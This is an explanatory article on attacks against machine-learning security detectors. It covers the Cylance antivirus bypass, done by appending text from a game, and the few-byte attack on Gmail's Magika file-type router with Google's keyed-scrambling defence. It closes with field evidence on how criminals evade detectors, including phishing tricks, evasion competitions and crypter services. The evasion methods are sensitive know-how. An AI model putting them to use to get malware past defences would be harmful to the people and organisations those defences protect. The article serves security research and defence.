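Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who run a security company in Sydney, describe the bypass in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). They write that they are not AI experts. The analysis, bypass and write-up took them about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They chose Cylance because it was well known, easy to download and close to the kind of "pure AI" product they wanted to test.

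The model shipped with the product and ran on the customer's computer. Cylance had encrypted it, but the researchers could use the product's code to score any file as often as they liked, and they later decrypted the model. This gave them white-box access. They never computed a gradient and instead looked for a weakness by studying how the product calculated scores.

The product measured many properties of a program and turned them into a list of 7,000 numbers, x. It then multiplied the list by three tables of weights, A, B and C:

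score = g(C · g(B · g(A · x)))

Here g is an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid. The first two steps each produced 256 numbers, and the last produced one, the score. It ran from −1 for the most malicious files to 1 for the most harmless, and the product's log showed it multiplied by 1,000. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features. Ashkenazy and Zini assumed that Cylance had started with far more features than the 7,000 it kept as the most useful, so both figures may be right.

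A separate mechanism could overrule the network's score. It held a few dozen groups of known programs, and a file that resembled one group closely enough received that group's verdict. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added this list to correct the network's mistakes quickly. One group was named after a popular online game.

### Why text from a game disguised unrelated malware

Making malware resemble the game closely enough to join its group looked hopeless, because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. But the list was still a useful clue, because if the game had caused enough false alarms to need an exception, Cylance might also have retrained the network to score it as harmless. The network might then have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

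Text was also easy to add. The product searched a large database for every piece of readable text in a file, and each match changed some of the 7,000 features, even if the program never used the text. When the researchers added text from the game to the end of a malicious file, the file behaved as before but its features changed a great deal.

Mimikatz, a tool that attackers use to steal Windows passwords, went from −852 to 999. Vice reports that WannaCry, the ransomware that hit hospitals around the world in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545. The evidence of malice was still in these files, but the new evidence outweighed it. The scores understate the size of the shift because the S-shaped function flattens near its limits. If the last function was the hyperbolic tangent, which has the same range as the scores, the total behind Mimikatz's score rose from about −1.3 to 4.9, nearly five times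 the change needed to reach zero.

The reason for this bias is less certain. Ashkenazy and Zini said in September 2019 that many other games worked just as well, so the network may have learned to trust games in general, or large commercial programs, rather than one game that Cylance had singled out. They did not publish a comparison with text from other kinds of harmless software. Permeh told Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files and that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

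The weakness resembles MalConv's vulnerability to appended bytes, but this attack was easier to repeat. Ashkenazy and Zini had always been able to get a particular file past a particular antivirus, but each file took time and expertise. With Cylance, after one person had studied the model, anyone with the text could disguise almost any malicious program without understanding the program or the model.

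### How often it worked

Five different success rates have been reported for the bypass. One comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about security flaws. Its vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (1 August 2019), describes the case and also gives the result of Cylance's own tests.

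| Source of the figure | Malicious files | Alteration | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten leading samples of May 2019 | Text added once | 100% |
| Vice, on the same research | 384 others | Text added once | About 84% |
| Skylight Cyber | The same 384 | Text added several times | 88.54% |
| CERT/CC | Not stated | Not stated | About 85% |
| Cylance, quoted by CERT/CC | Not stated | Not stated | 50% |

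The "close to 90%" in most accounts refers to the 88.54% result (340 of 384 files), which depends on adding the text more than once. A single addition raised the average score of the 384 files from −0.92 to 0.63, and repeated additions raised it to 0.75. CERT/CC presents its 85% as a reported figure, not the result of its own test, so it is probably the researchers' result, rounded, and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

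The bypass worked on all ten of the leading malware samples listed by the Center for Internet Security, but this adds little evidence because the sample is so small. If the true success rate were 84%, the bypass would still work on all ten about one time in six.

Chance can't explain Cylance's 50%, however. At that rate, ten out of ten files would pass about once in a thousand tries, and 84% of 384 files would pass practically never. Cylance must have used different files, a different version of the product or a different way of counting. CERT/CC calls the figure a "bypass creation success rate", which could mean the share of attempts that succeeded rather than the share of files. Without the details, nobody can say which rate better describes an ordinary attack, and each side had a reason to prefer its own number. The difference matters little to an attacker, because if half of all malicious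 files pass after a change that takes seconds, an attacker whose first file fails can try another. CERT/CC concluded that the effort would be low at either rate.

The researchers also ran some of their altered hacking tools on virtual machines with the antivirus switched on, and it did not stop them. This is better evidence than most of the laboratory studies offer, because it shows that the files still worked and that no other part of the product blocked them. But Skylight Cyber doesn't say which optional protections were on. Cylance later advised customers to set two of them, memory protection and script control, to block threats.

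### The dispute over disclosure

Ashkenazy and Zini told a journalist about the bypass before they told Cylance, and published their post on 18 July 2019. Security researchers usually give a company time to prepare a fix before they publish. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure "completely irresponsible", and Integris IT, which supports businesses using the product, said it put users at risk. Ashkenazy answered that he would have reported a software vulnerability, but that this was only a "passive bypass". He pointed out that the post left out the information needed to recreate the bypass, and he gave Cylance the technical details afterwards.

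His first argument is weak. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. An antivirus enforces a policy of keeping malware from running, so a reliable way past it seems to qualify. Spring and colleagues, two of whom wrote the note on Cylance, see a wider conflict here between machine learning researchers, who tend to publish attacks without warning anyone who uses the model, and security specialists, most of whom expect coordination.

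The official records were also unclear about whether the bypass was a vulnerability. By 2020, the rules of CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, counted an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. Cylance called the bypass a vulnerability, yet CERT/CC lists no CVE number for it. Many organisations use CVE numbers to decide what to patch, so they are more likely to miss a flaw without one.

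Ashkenazy's second argument was valid for about seven weeks. On 7 September, he and Zini named the game at a conference and published the text that bypassed the antivirus. They also reported that the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus, was still vulnerable, but they had not been able to check the company edition.

The two sides also disagreed about the word "universal". Ashkenazy and Zini used it because a single addition worked on almost any malicious file. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed that the technique could bypass "the anti-malware component of the product", but three days later denied that it was universal and said it affected one of several such components in certain circumstances. These claims are compatible because the addition did not have to be tailored to each file, but it failed on at least a tenth of the larger sample and did not affect defences outside the antivirus.

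### The fix and what it left open

On 21 July BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced a fix with three parts:

- New controls in the parser, the component that reads and measures a file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- A stronger model, which detects when certain features carry disproportionate weight.
- Removal of the features that were easiest to tamper with.

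Cylance had already corrected the scoring in its cloud service and promised an update for customers' computers within days. CERT/CC wrote that any affected product that had connected to Cylance since 21 July should have received the patch automatically.

Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take longer. He told SearchSecurity that blocking the particular text would be quick but easy to get around. Removing the bias, he said, would mean choosing new features, relying much less on text, retraining the model and checking it thoroughly. The bias was also useful because it prevented false alarms on games. Permeh thought retraining would not take long.

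CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published text and make similar tricks harder to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgement on the model's similarity to neural networks that researchers had already fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. Later experiments found plenty of room for harmless changes in Windows programs, which supports CERT/CC's judgement, but they tested research detectors rather than Cylance's patched model.

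At BlackBerry Cylance's request, the testing firm SE Labs tested the fix. It altered common malware using the researchers' technique and some others, and the updated product detected every variation, according to the company's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The announcement doesn't specify how many files were used or whether the testers analyzed the new model for new weaknesses, as an adaptive attacker would. The test is therefore good evidence that the fix stopped the known attack, but it is barely relevant to CERT/CC's prediction.

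CERT/CC also thought the same kind of analysis would probably expose weak features in other antivirus software that relies on machine learning. Ashkenazy suspected the same of two smaller AI-based competitors but had tested neither. Microsoft said its antivirus already had some protection because the company had added monotone models in late 2018.

### Whether criminals used it

There is no known record of criminals using the Cylance bypass. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which copies its entry from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the case as an exercise. Criminal use could have gone unnoticed, because the product would have recorded a disguised file as harmless and a victim might never have learned why the antivirus failed.

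The closest known parallel dates from early 2020, when criminals put text from news articles into two widespread malware families, TrickBot and Emotet. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes Emotet samples that the company itself found. In TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection*, Vitali Kremez of the security company SentinelLabs compares the method to the Cylance bypass, but according to the article, nobody knew whether the text helped the criminals.

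### What a customer with other defences stood to lose

The bypass changed how the antivirus classified a file. An attacker still had to get the file onto the computer, often past an email or web filter, and CERT/CC recommended such extra layers of protection. Adding text to the file doesn't change the malware's own code, so a signature that matches part of that code will still work, but one that matches a digital fingerprint of the whole file will not.

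Some invented figures show how much another layer helps. Suppose an email filter stops 95% of malicious attachments and the antivirus stops 99% of those that reach it. Suppose also that the added text doesn't affect the filter but lets 84% of the files the antivirus would have caught get through.

| Malicious attachments that get through, out of 10,000 | Before the bypass | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|
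| Antivirus only | 100 | about 8,400 |
| Email filter and antivirus | 5 | about 420 |

The filter still blocks 95% of the attacks, but 84 times as many get through as before, whether a customer has both layers or only the antivirus. One infection can be enough to lock a company's files, so 420 infections would still be a serious risk. Software that monitors what programs do after they start could reduce that number further, and Cylance sold such a product separately.

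Some customers also had to wait for the patch. BD, a medical device maker, was still validating Cylance's fix when it published its *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability*. The bulletin lists nine BD products, including laboratory systems, whose workstations could run the antivirus. BD had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw on its products, but until the fix was validated, it advised customers to back up their data and disconnect any system that showed signs of an attack.

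## The attack on Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail also protects its users with several layers of defence, but the layers depend on each other because a small neural network called Magika helps decide which scanner examines each attachment. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind showed that an attacker could make Magika choose the wrong scanner by changing a few bytes of a file. Several of them had built Magika, and they worked with Google engineers to deploy a defence.

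### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Gmail handles too many attachments to run every test on every file. It scans more than 300 billion a week, according to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). At that rate, a scanner that took one second per file would need about 500,000 processors running around the clock.

Nasr and colleagues describe how Gmail scans attachments in three stages to limit computation. A fast signature check first looks for obvious signs of malware. If it finds none, one or more classifiers identify the attachment's file type, such as PDF, Windows program or script. Gmail then sends the file to a scanner specialised for that type.

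In 2020, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next. This limits what signatures can catch, so Gmail relies on specialised scanners for the harder cases. Google's newest scanner at the time had a separate neural network and document analyser for each file type. The analyser took the document apart, extracted any macros (small programs inside Office documents) and undid attempts to disguise them. An analyser built for one format can extract little from a file in another.

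File types are hard to identify reliably. The sender can change the extension, such as .pdf, because it is only part of the file's name. Many formats begin with fixed "magic bytes", but an attacker may be able to alter those too, and scripts often have none. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, show that spaces around an equals sign were enough to make a standard tool label a line of JavaScript as plain text.

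Google trained Magika, Gmail's file-type classifier, on 24 million files. The version described in the Magika paper reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, or 1,536 bytes in all, however large the file is. The network then estimates a probability for each of 113 file types. Each type has its own threshold, and if no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label such as "unknown". It takes about 6 milliseconds per file and had an average F1 score of 99% on 1.2 million test files.

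Magika improved Gmail's protection against ordinary malware. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that it sends Office scanners several million files a day that the older methods would not have sent them. According to Google's *Magika* (2024), specialised document scanners now examine 11% more files, and only 3% of files remain unidentified.

### Why misrouting is the easier attack

To fool Magika, an attacker only has to change some of the 1,536 bytes it reads, and those need not include the malicious content. Fooling a PDF scanner requires hiding that content from software that takes PDFs apart to find it. The attack on Magika works if it labels the file as any of the other 112 types and the scanner for that type misses the malware. A generic label might also work, depending on which scanners Gmail uses for unidentified files.

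Criminals already misroute files without machine learning. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) studies polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats at once. A scanner may treat a polyglot as a harmless picture while another program runs it as a script. Koch and colleagues found 15 attacks that used polyglots in public threat reports, including one that delivered IcedID, malware that steals banking details. They also cite a test in which four leading commercial products missed all 199 malicious polyglots. They think the products took the files for images and never examined the hidden Java programs, but they could not prove it.

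An attacker can also get an attachment past an email filter without fooling a neural network if the filter and the recipient's email program interpret the same message differently. *Inbox Invasion* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, presented a systematic way to find such differences and tested it on 16 attachment detectors, including Gmail's, and seven email programs.

### How few bytes it took

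Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones. The researchers checked this by sending several files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public version's. They could therefore carry out a white-box attack locally, without querying Gmail.

The attack adapts a method that Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find text that changes how a language model responds to a request. A byte can only take whole values from 0 to 255, so an attacker can't shift it by a tiny amount along the gradient, as was possible in the scan example. The method uses the gradient to find promising bytes to change, tries other values for them, keeps the change that misleads the model most, and repeats.

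The test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each of Magika's 113 types. They came from Magika's test data, from which its developers had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged, so most were presumably harmless. Using harmless files is reasonable here, since Magika identifies file types and doesn't check for malware. But the success rates therefore measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware reached an inbox.

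In the first experiment, the attack could change any byte, even if that stopped the file from opening. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make the classifier misidentify over half the files, and changing five was enough for 90%.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the file format intact, as an attack on real files must, by changing only bytes that programs ignore or treat as free text, such as comments. They tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, and with enough changes it always succeeded. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

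The 13-byte result therefore covers seven formats, not 113. If the researchers used the same ten files per type, it comes from about 70 files. The only files they confirmed still worked as malware were those in their Gmail demonstration. For the rest, the evidence that they still work is that the changes stayed within parts of the file that should not affect what it does.

Thirteen bytes is about 0.0004% of a 3 MB file but 0.8% of what Magika reads. An attacker could also change far more than that, since the researchers say most common binary formats let an attacker make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes among the first 2,048.

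### The test on Gmail itself

The researchers then tried to get a malicious file through the full Gmail system. They had the Gmail team's permission and sent the file only to a second account of their own. Gmail delivered it, but the test conditions limit what this proves.

The researchers chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that the signature check would not stop it. This is a fair way to represent an attacker with new malware, but the test does not show whether the attack would work with malware that the signature check recognises.

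An attack on Magika alone would have failed. The researchers also had to remove the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to its PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. Gmail blocked files ending in .exe before they were uploaded. The researchers also had to alter the PDF so that traditional file-type tools would not recognise it either.

A file without an extension is less useful to an attacker. The altered PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can recognise a PDF from its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to add the extension, and some people would hesitate to open such a file.

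The demonstration used a single PDF, and the researchers report no result for the same file without the changes aimed at Magika. Popular scanners already missed this PDF, so Gmail's own PDF scanner might have missed it even without those changes. The test shows that a malicious file could pass through Gmail with Magika fooled. It is weaker evidence that the file got through because Magika was fooled, and it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

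### What misrouting does to layered defences

Some invented figures show how much could depend on the router. Suppose the signature check misses 40% of malicious files. Of those, the right specialised scanner misses 5% and the wrong one misses 80%. With correct routing, Gmail delivers

0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2%

of the malicious files. If all of them go to the wrong scanner, it delivers

0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, or 32%.

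Out of 10,000 malicious files, 3,200 would reach inboxes instead of 200, even though every scanner works as well as before. The wrong scanner misses 16 times as many files as the right one, and, as in the Cylance example, the other layer doesn't change that ratio. For new malware that the signature check always misses, the delivery rate would rise from 5% to 80%.

Not every attempt at misrouting succeeds. If a share s of the files goes to the wrong scanner, the share delivered is

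0.40 × [0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.80 × s] = 0.02 + 0.30 × s.

| Malicious files sent to the wrong scanner | Malicious files delivered |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 35% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 29% |
| All | 32% |

In this example, misrouting one file in five lets through four times as many files as perfect routing would. Gmail's real miss rates may be very different, and the example leaves out its other safeguards. Google wrote in 2020 that its new document scanner ran in parallel with older ones and that all of them contributed to the final decision, so misrouting a file may remove only some of the protection.

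### Defences that determined attackers overcame

Nasr and colleagues next examined how much harder the attack becomes if Gmail runs a different model from the public one. They assumed the attacker knows Magika's design, its training method and the defence in use, and can collect similar training data. The attacker lacks only the parameters of Gmail's model and any secret built into it, and so has to rely on substitute models.

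The simplest defense is to retrain Magika from a different random starting point. With ten changed bytes, an attack developed on one such model fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attack was developed directly on the target. But searching for changes that fooled several substitute models at once raised the success rate towards that of a direct attack. Changing the network's architecture also helped at first, but using substitutes with a variety of architectures made the attack stronger again.

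They then tried hiding which parts of the file the model reads. Gmail's version would still read 1,536 bytes, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. Attacks using a single substitute model did much worse against this defence. An attacker with enough computing power could still train up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions and succeed more than 90% of the time. The attacker could reduce this work by sending test files to the target, working out the likely positions from its outputs, and training substitutes only for those.

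A model adversarially trained on files with up to five changed bytes resisted small attacks, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Training against ten-byte attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte attacks reduced it to below 90%. If accuracy fell by two percentage points across 300 billion attachments a week, Gmail would misidentify 6 billion more of them. The real number would depend on the mix of file types people send, which is very different from the equal mix in the test set. Still, a service of this size can hardly accept such a loss to stop an attack that few people may try.

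The last of these defences, from *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022), changes the public model instead of the private one. The paper studies companies that keep a large model on their servers and release a smaller version for phones. An attacker can use the small model as a substitute for the large one. Across 19 pairs of image classifiers, doing so reduced the number of queries an attack needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

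Hong and colleagues therefore trained the released model to have gradients unlike those of the private one, a method they call similarity unpairing. In the version for Magika, training minimises

L = L_error + λ · C,

where L_error measures the public model's mistakes, C measures how closely its gradients point in the same direction as the private model's, and λ sets how much weight the second goal receives. The public model stayed accurate, and attacks based on it alone transferred less well. Attackers who used the same method to train more substitutes recovered much of what they had lost.

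All these attackers eventually succeeded because there were too few plausible versions of Gmail's model. By training enough substitutes, they could find changes that worked on nearly all of them.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Google deployed has an enormous number of possible versions because it scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. The scrambling uses part of AES, a standard encryption method. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's input makes 96 blocks. In each round, AES replaces every byte according to a fixed table, rearranges the bytes within the block, mixes them and combines the result with material from the key. Full AES uses at least ten rounds, but the Gmail version uses only one. Engineers trained its network on input scrambled this way.

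One round is a compromise, because accuracy fell sharply in tests with more rounds, where a change to one byte affects more of the block. The same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block, so the network can still learn a pattern from the fixed bytes at the start of a format. Accuracy also fell when the researchers linked the blocks so that each depended on the ones before it. They suspect the method works here because file types look so different from one another, and are unsure whether it would suit tasks with subtler patterns. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file.

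An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but a byte change that misleads those models becomes a different change under Gmail's key. The researchers simulated an attacker with 512 substitutes, each using a different key. Even after changing 50 bytes, this attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, and some of those successes may have been ordinary classification errors. In the invented example above, 8% of malicious files would get through at a 20% misrouting rate, compared with 29% at the original attack's 90% rate.

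The defence does not stop an attacker who obtains the key and the private model's parameters. If the key leaked, Google would have to retrain the network as well as change the key, because the network was trained on input scrambled with that key. The defence also does not rule out attacks by someone who can query the live system many times and learn from its answers. In the researchers' tests, attacking the target directly worked better than transferring attacks from substitutes. Changing many bytes can cause errors even if the attacker picks the values at random, and attacks developed on unrelated models may still transfer.

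Fifty bytes is also well within reach of an attacker, who can send more than one file. If each of ten variants had an independent 20% chance of fooling Magika, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. Variants of the same file would probably tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, and a series of blocked attachments might draw attention to the sender. Still, the defence makes this attack less reliable but doesn't rule it out, and it does nothing about malware that the right scanner misses.

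Earlier attempts to protect image classifiers with secret keys give reason for caution. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that one such method withstood attackers who guessed keys or trained substitute models with their own keys. But Rusu, Calian and colleagues designed an attack for key-based defences and defeated an existing defence of this kind in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence, so other researchers can train a copy with their own key and look for a similar attack.

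### Whether to publish a model that protects a service

In their description of Magika, Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers could use the open model to find changes that mislead it. They thought that doing this automatically while keeping the file usable might be difficult. The 13-byte attack shows that it was feasible for common formats, at least for experts.

Publishing the exact parameters in use meant that attackers no longer needed substitute models. Knowing the architecture and training method also helped them. In the transfer experiments, attackers who had this information but not the parameters came close to the success rate of a direct attack when they used enough substitutes. Keeping only the parameters private would therefore have slowed a well-resourced attacker down, but probably not for long.

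Open release also has benefits. By November 2025, people were downloading Magika more than a million times a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), and it could recognise more than 200 file types. Outsiders can measure its weaknesses and build on its design. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff did so at the security company CrowdStrike in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026). They found Magika accurate but too slow for their purposes, and built a model for text files that had an 8% higher F1 score and ran almost four times as fast. Their comparison would have been much harder if Google had kept Magika private.

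Nasr and colleagues argue that open release lets researchers study realistic attacks and develop better defences. The Gmail study supports this argument less than it may appear to, because they worked for Google and some of them had made the model, so they could presumably have tested it even if it had been private. Outside researchers would have had a harder time.

Neither benefit requires Gmail to run the same parameters that everyone can download. Google can publish an accurate model and the method behind it, and keep only a key secret. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers this way, on the principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Nasr and colleagues say that with their defence, access to the public version gives an attacker no advantage. That claim is stronger than an experiment with 512 substitutes can support, but the approach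 seems better than publishing the production model or relying on secrecy alone. It suits Gmail because the key stays on Google's servers. Cylance's model ran on customers' computers, where a key would have been less safe.

The team kept the attack code private and offered access only to universities. Because the attack adapts published methods, withholding the code probably delays skilled attackers a little and is more of a deterrent to less skilled ones.

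Gmail's new defence doesn't protect other organisations that use the public model to route suspicious files. They could train a version with their own key, but Google cannot share its training data, so they would have to collect millions of files first. When Google announced Magika 1.0 in November 2025, a month after the study, it reported support for more file types, higher speed and better accuracy, but did not mention resistance to deliberate attacks.

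## What attackers do in practice

Researchers carried out the attacks on Cylance and Gmail and published what they did. Criminals rarely explain their methods, so evidence about them has to come from incident reports, security companies' logs and the services that criminals buy. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures, and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The team, which included staff from Meta and the Norton Research Group, then examined a month of logs from a commercial detector.

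### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company to steal passwords. The detector in this study classifies a page by its appearance. Several image classifiers detect logos and forms and compare the page with genuine sites. The system combines their results into a score and blocks or allows the page. If the score is uncertain, the system also sends the page to a human analyst.

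The researchers took the logs for July 2022 and kept only pages connected with the 40 domains that phishers imitated most. The detector had processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and had been uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers independently looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100. That took 4,600 screenshots, so about 2% qualified. The rest had been hard for the detector to classify because they differed from its training data, for example by showing a company's new logo.

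| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name altered or restyled | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Some pages combined several of these tricks. Rarer ones included patterned backgrounds, overlapping forms and misspelt login words such as "Passwrd". Many of the tricks keep software from reading text in images, especially a company name inside a logo. Phishers have done this for decades. Anyone with an image editor can blur a logo without knowing how the detector works.

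Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that some of the phishers had used gradients. A blurred logo looks the same whether the attacker guessed how much to blur it or calculated the amount on a substitute model, so only the attacker could confirm which method was used. The researchers thought guessing was far more likely, because it takes little effort and it worked.

The study covers only pages to which the detector gave uncertain scores. A highly successful attack would have received a confident "harmless" score, so no analyst would have seen the page. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, and a gradient attack on an image can be too faint to see. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but it would probably have missed the best gradient attacks if there were any.

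Nobody seems to have found a real attacker using gradients since then in the related field of network intrusion detection, where software looks for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of this, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not a new search.

### What won the malware competitions

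Competitions show more clearly how skilled people attack a detector when they can choose any method. In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which began in 2019, contestants had to alter malicious Windows programs so that they evaded machine learning detectors but still worked.

In 2020 the competition also let teams enter detectors. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a detector had to catch at least 90% of malware, flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Two entries qualified, and the organisers added a model trained on EMBER. Attackers received 50 malicious programs and could send altered versions to all three detectors, which returned a probability. About 60 people registered, and five got a working file past at least one detector, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*.

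Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, got all 50 programs past all three detectors. They encoded each one, hid it inside another program and added unused imports. One of the three detectors was their own, which helped. The winning detector, by Quiring and colleagues, combined signatures and static models with a component designed to detect attackers who query the detector repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted, but none of the winning files.

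In the last five days of the contest, a bug made the system accept altered programs even if they crashed. The apparent winner dropped down the ranking once the organiser noticed. Researchers who never run their altered files could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

The organiser also uploaded several versions of ten of the contest files to VirusTotal. On average, 79% of the engines flagged the originals, 62% flagged the winners' versions, and 53% flagged the originals after he wrapped them with a standard archiving tool. Ten files are too few for a precise comparison, but the winning entry did no better here than a tool many people already have.

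The 2021 contest was harder, with six detectors, and nobody got every file past all of them. The top contestants got between 25 and 32 files through, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*. Ceschin and Botacin won again, both as attackers and as defenders. Contestants reported using many of the same methods as in earlier years, such as disguising a program's structure or hiding code that the program unpacks in memory.

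CUJO AI also reports that the best detectors let through fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 altered files. That is still up to about 180 files, and a contestant could keep trying until one passed.

### Why query counts misstate the cost of an attack

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries it needs. A phishing contest held alongside the 2021 malware contest shows how misleading that can be. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1, while the pages still looked the same. The most successful evasions won, and the number of queries settled ties. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

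| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The fourth-place team used 31 times as many queries as the winners, but it probably automated its search and spent little effort on it. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and finished on the last day. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days.

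If every day up to the last submission is counted, the winners worked at most 84 person-days and the third-place contestant at most 12. On this count, the winners used 288 fewer queries but worked 72 more person-days. Outside a contest, that would be worthwhile only if avoiding each query were worth at least a quarter of a day's work. The gap in effort may be much smaller, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did and nobody recorded the hours worked.

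The rules also shaped the result, because contestants could win a tie by using fewer queries. A criminal would save queries only if they cost money or attracted attention. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors with a substitute model, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw that the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account, because the winners had known for weeks that they had to beat 608 queries.

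Repeated test posts do attract attention on some services. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, which check whether the user is a bot, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves unlike a normal user's, and whether the content breaks the rules. The first layer blocks anyone who sends test posts in rapid succession. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer removed it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The contest's detectors, by contrast, returned an exact probability for every page.

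### Why a better perturbation may not pay

In July 2022, staff at the antivirus company Sophos explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not their first concern. Konstantin Berlin, its head of AI, argued that calculating a perturbation is easier than building a tool that produces many files with nothing in common for a defender to recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale. He also asked why his team should put this threat first when so many common attacks already got past detectors.

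Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, replied that an automatic search through harmless-looking changes can still find blind spots in complicated systems, and that defences against such searches make attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides were right but had different attackers in mind. Berlin was thinking of mass campaigns, whereas an attacker who wants to get one file into one company may not care if the method stops working the same day.

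The economic argument is easy to write down. Suppose a criminal sends out N copies of a program, and each copy that evades detection earns v on average. A simple disguise costs C₁ and gets a share p₁ past the detector, while an optimised perturbation costs C₂ and gets p₂ past. The optimised version is worth the trouble only if

N · v · (p₂ − p₁) > C₂ − C₁.

In an invented example, an attacker sends out 10,000 copies and earns $2 for each one that succeeds. A simple disguise costs $200 and works 60% of the time, while an optimised perturbation costs $10,000 and works 90% of the time. The simple disguise earns $11,800 after costs and the optimised perturbation earns $8,000, because the perturbation brings in $6,000 more but costs $9,800 more. If the simple disguise worked 85% of the time, the perturbation would bring in only $1,000 more.

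Criminals can buy simple disguises for their malware. A crypter is a packer designed to evade antivirus, usually by encrypting the malware until it runs. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studies the trade in crypters on an underground forum. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes sellers who keep the packing software to themselves, update it as detectors improve, and charge by subscription or per use. Their customers can get a new disguise without understanding how detectors work.

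Criminals can also test the result before they release it, using counter-antivirus services that show whether security software would detect their files. On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish partners, seized four domains that had offered crypting and counter-antivirus tools (The Hacker News, 2025). One of the seized services was AVCheck, which Dutch police describe as among the largest of its kind. According to The Record, the police called crypting services an "essential step in deploying malware".

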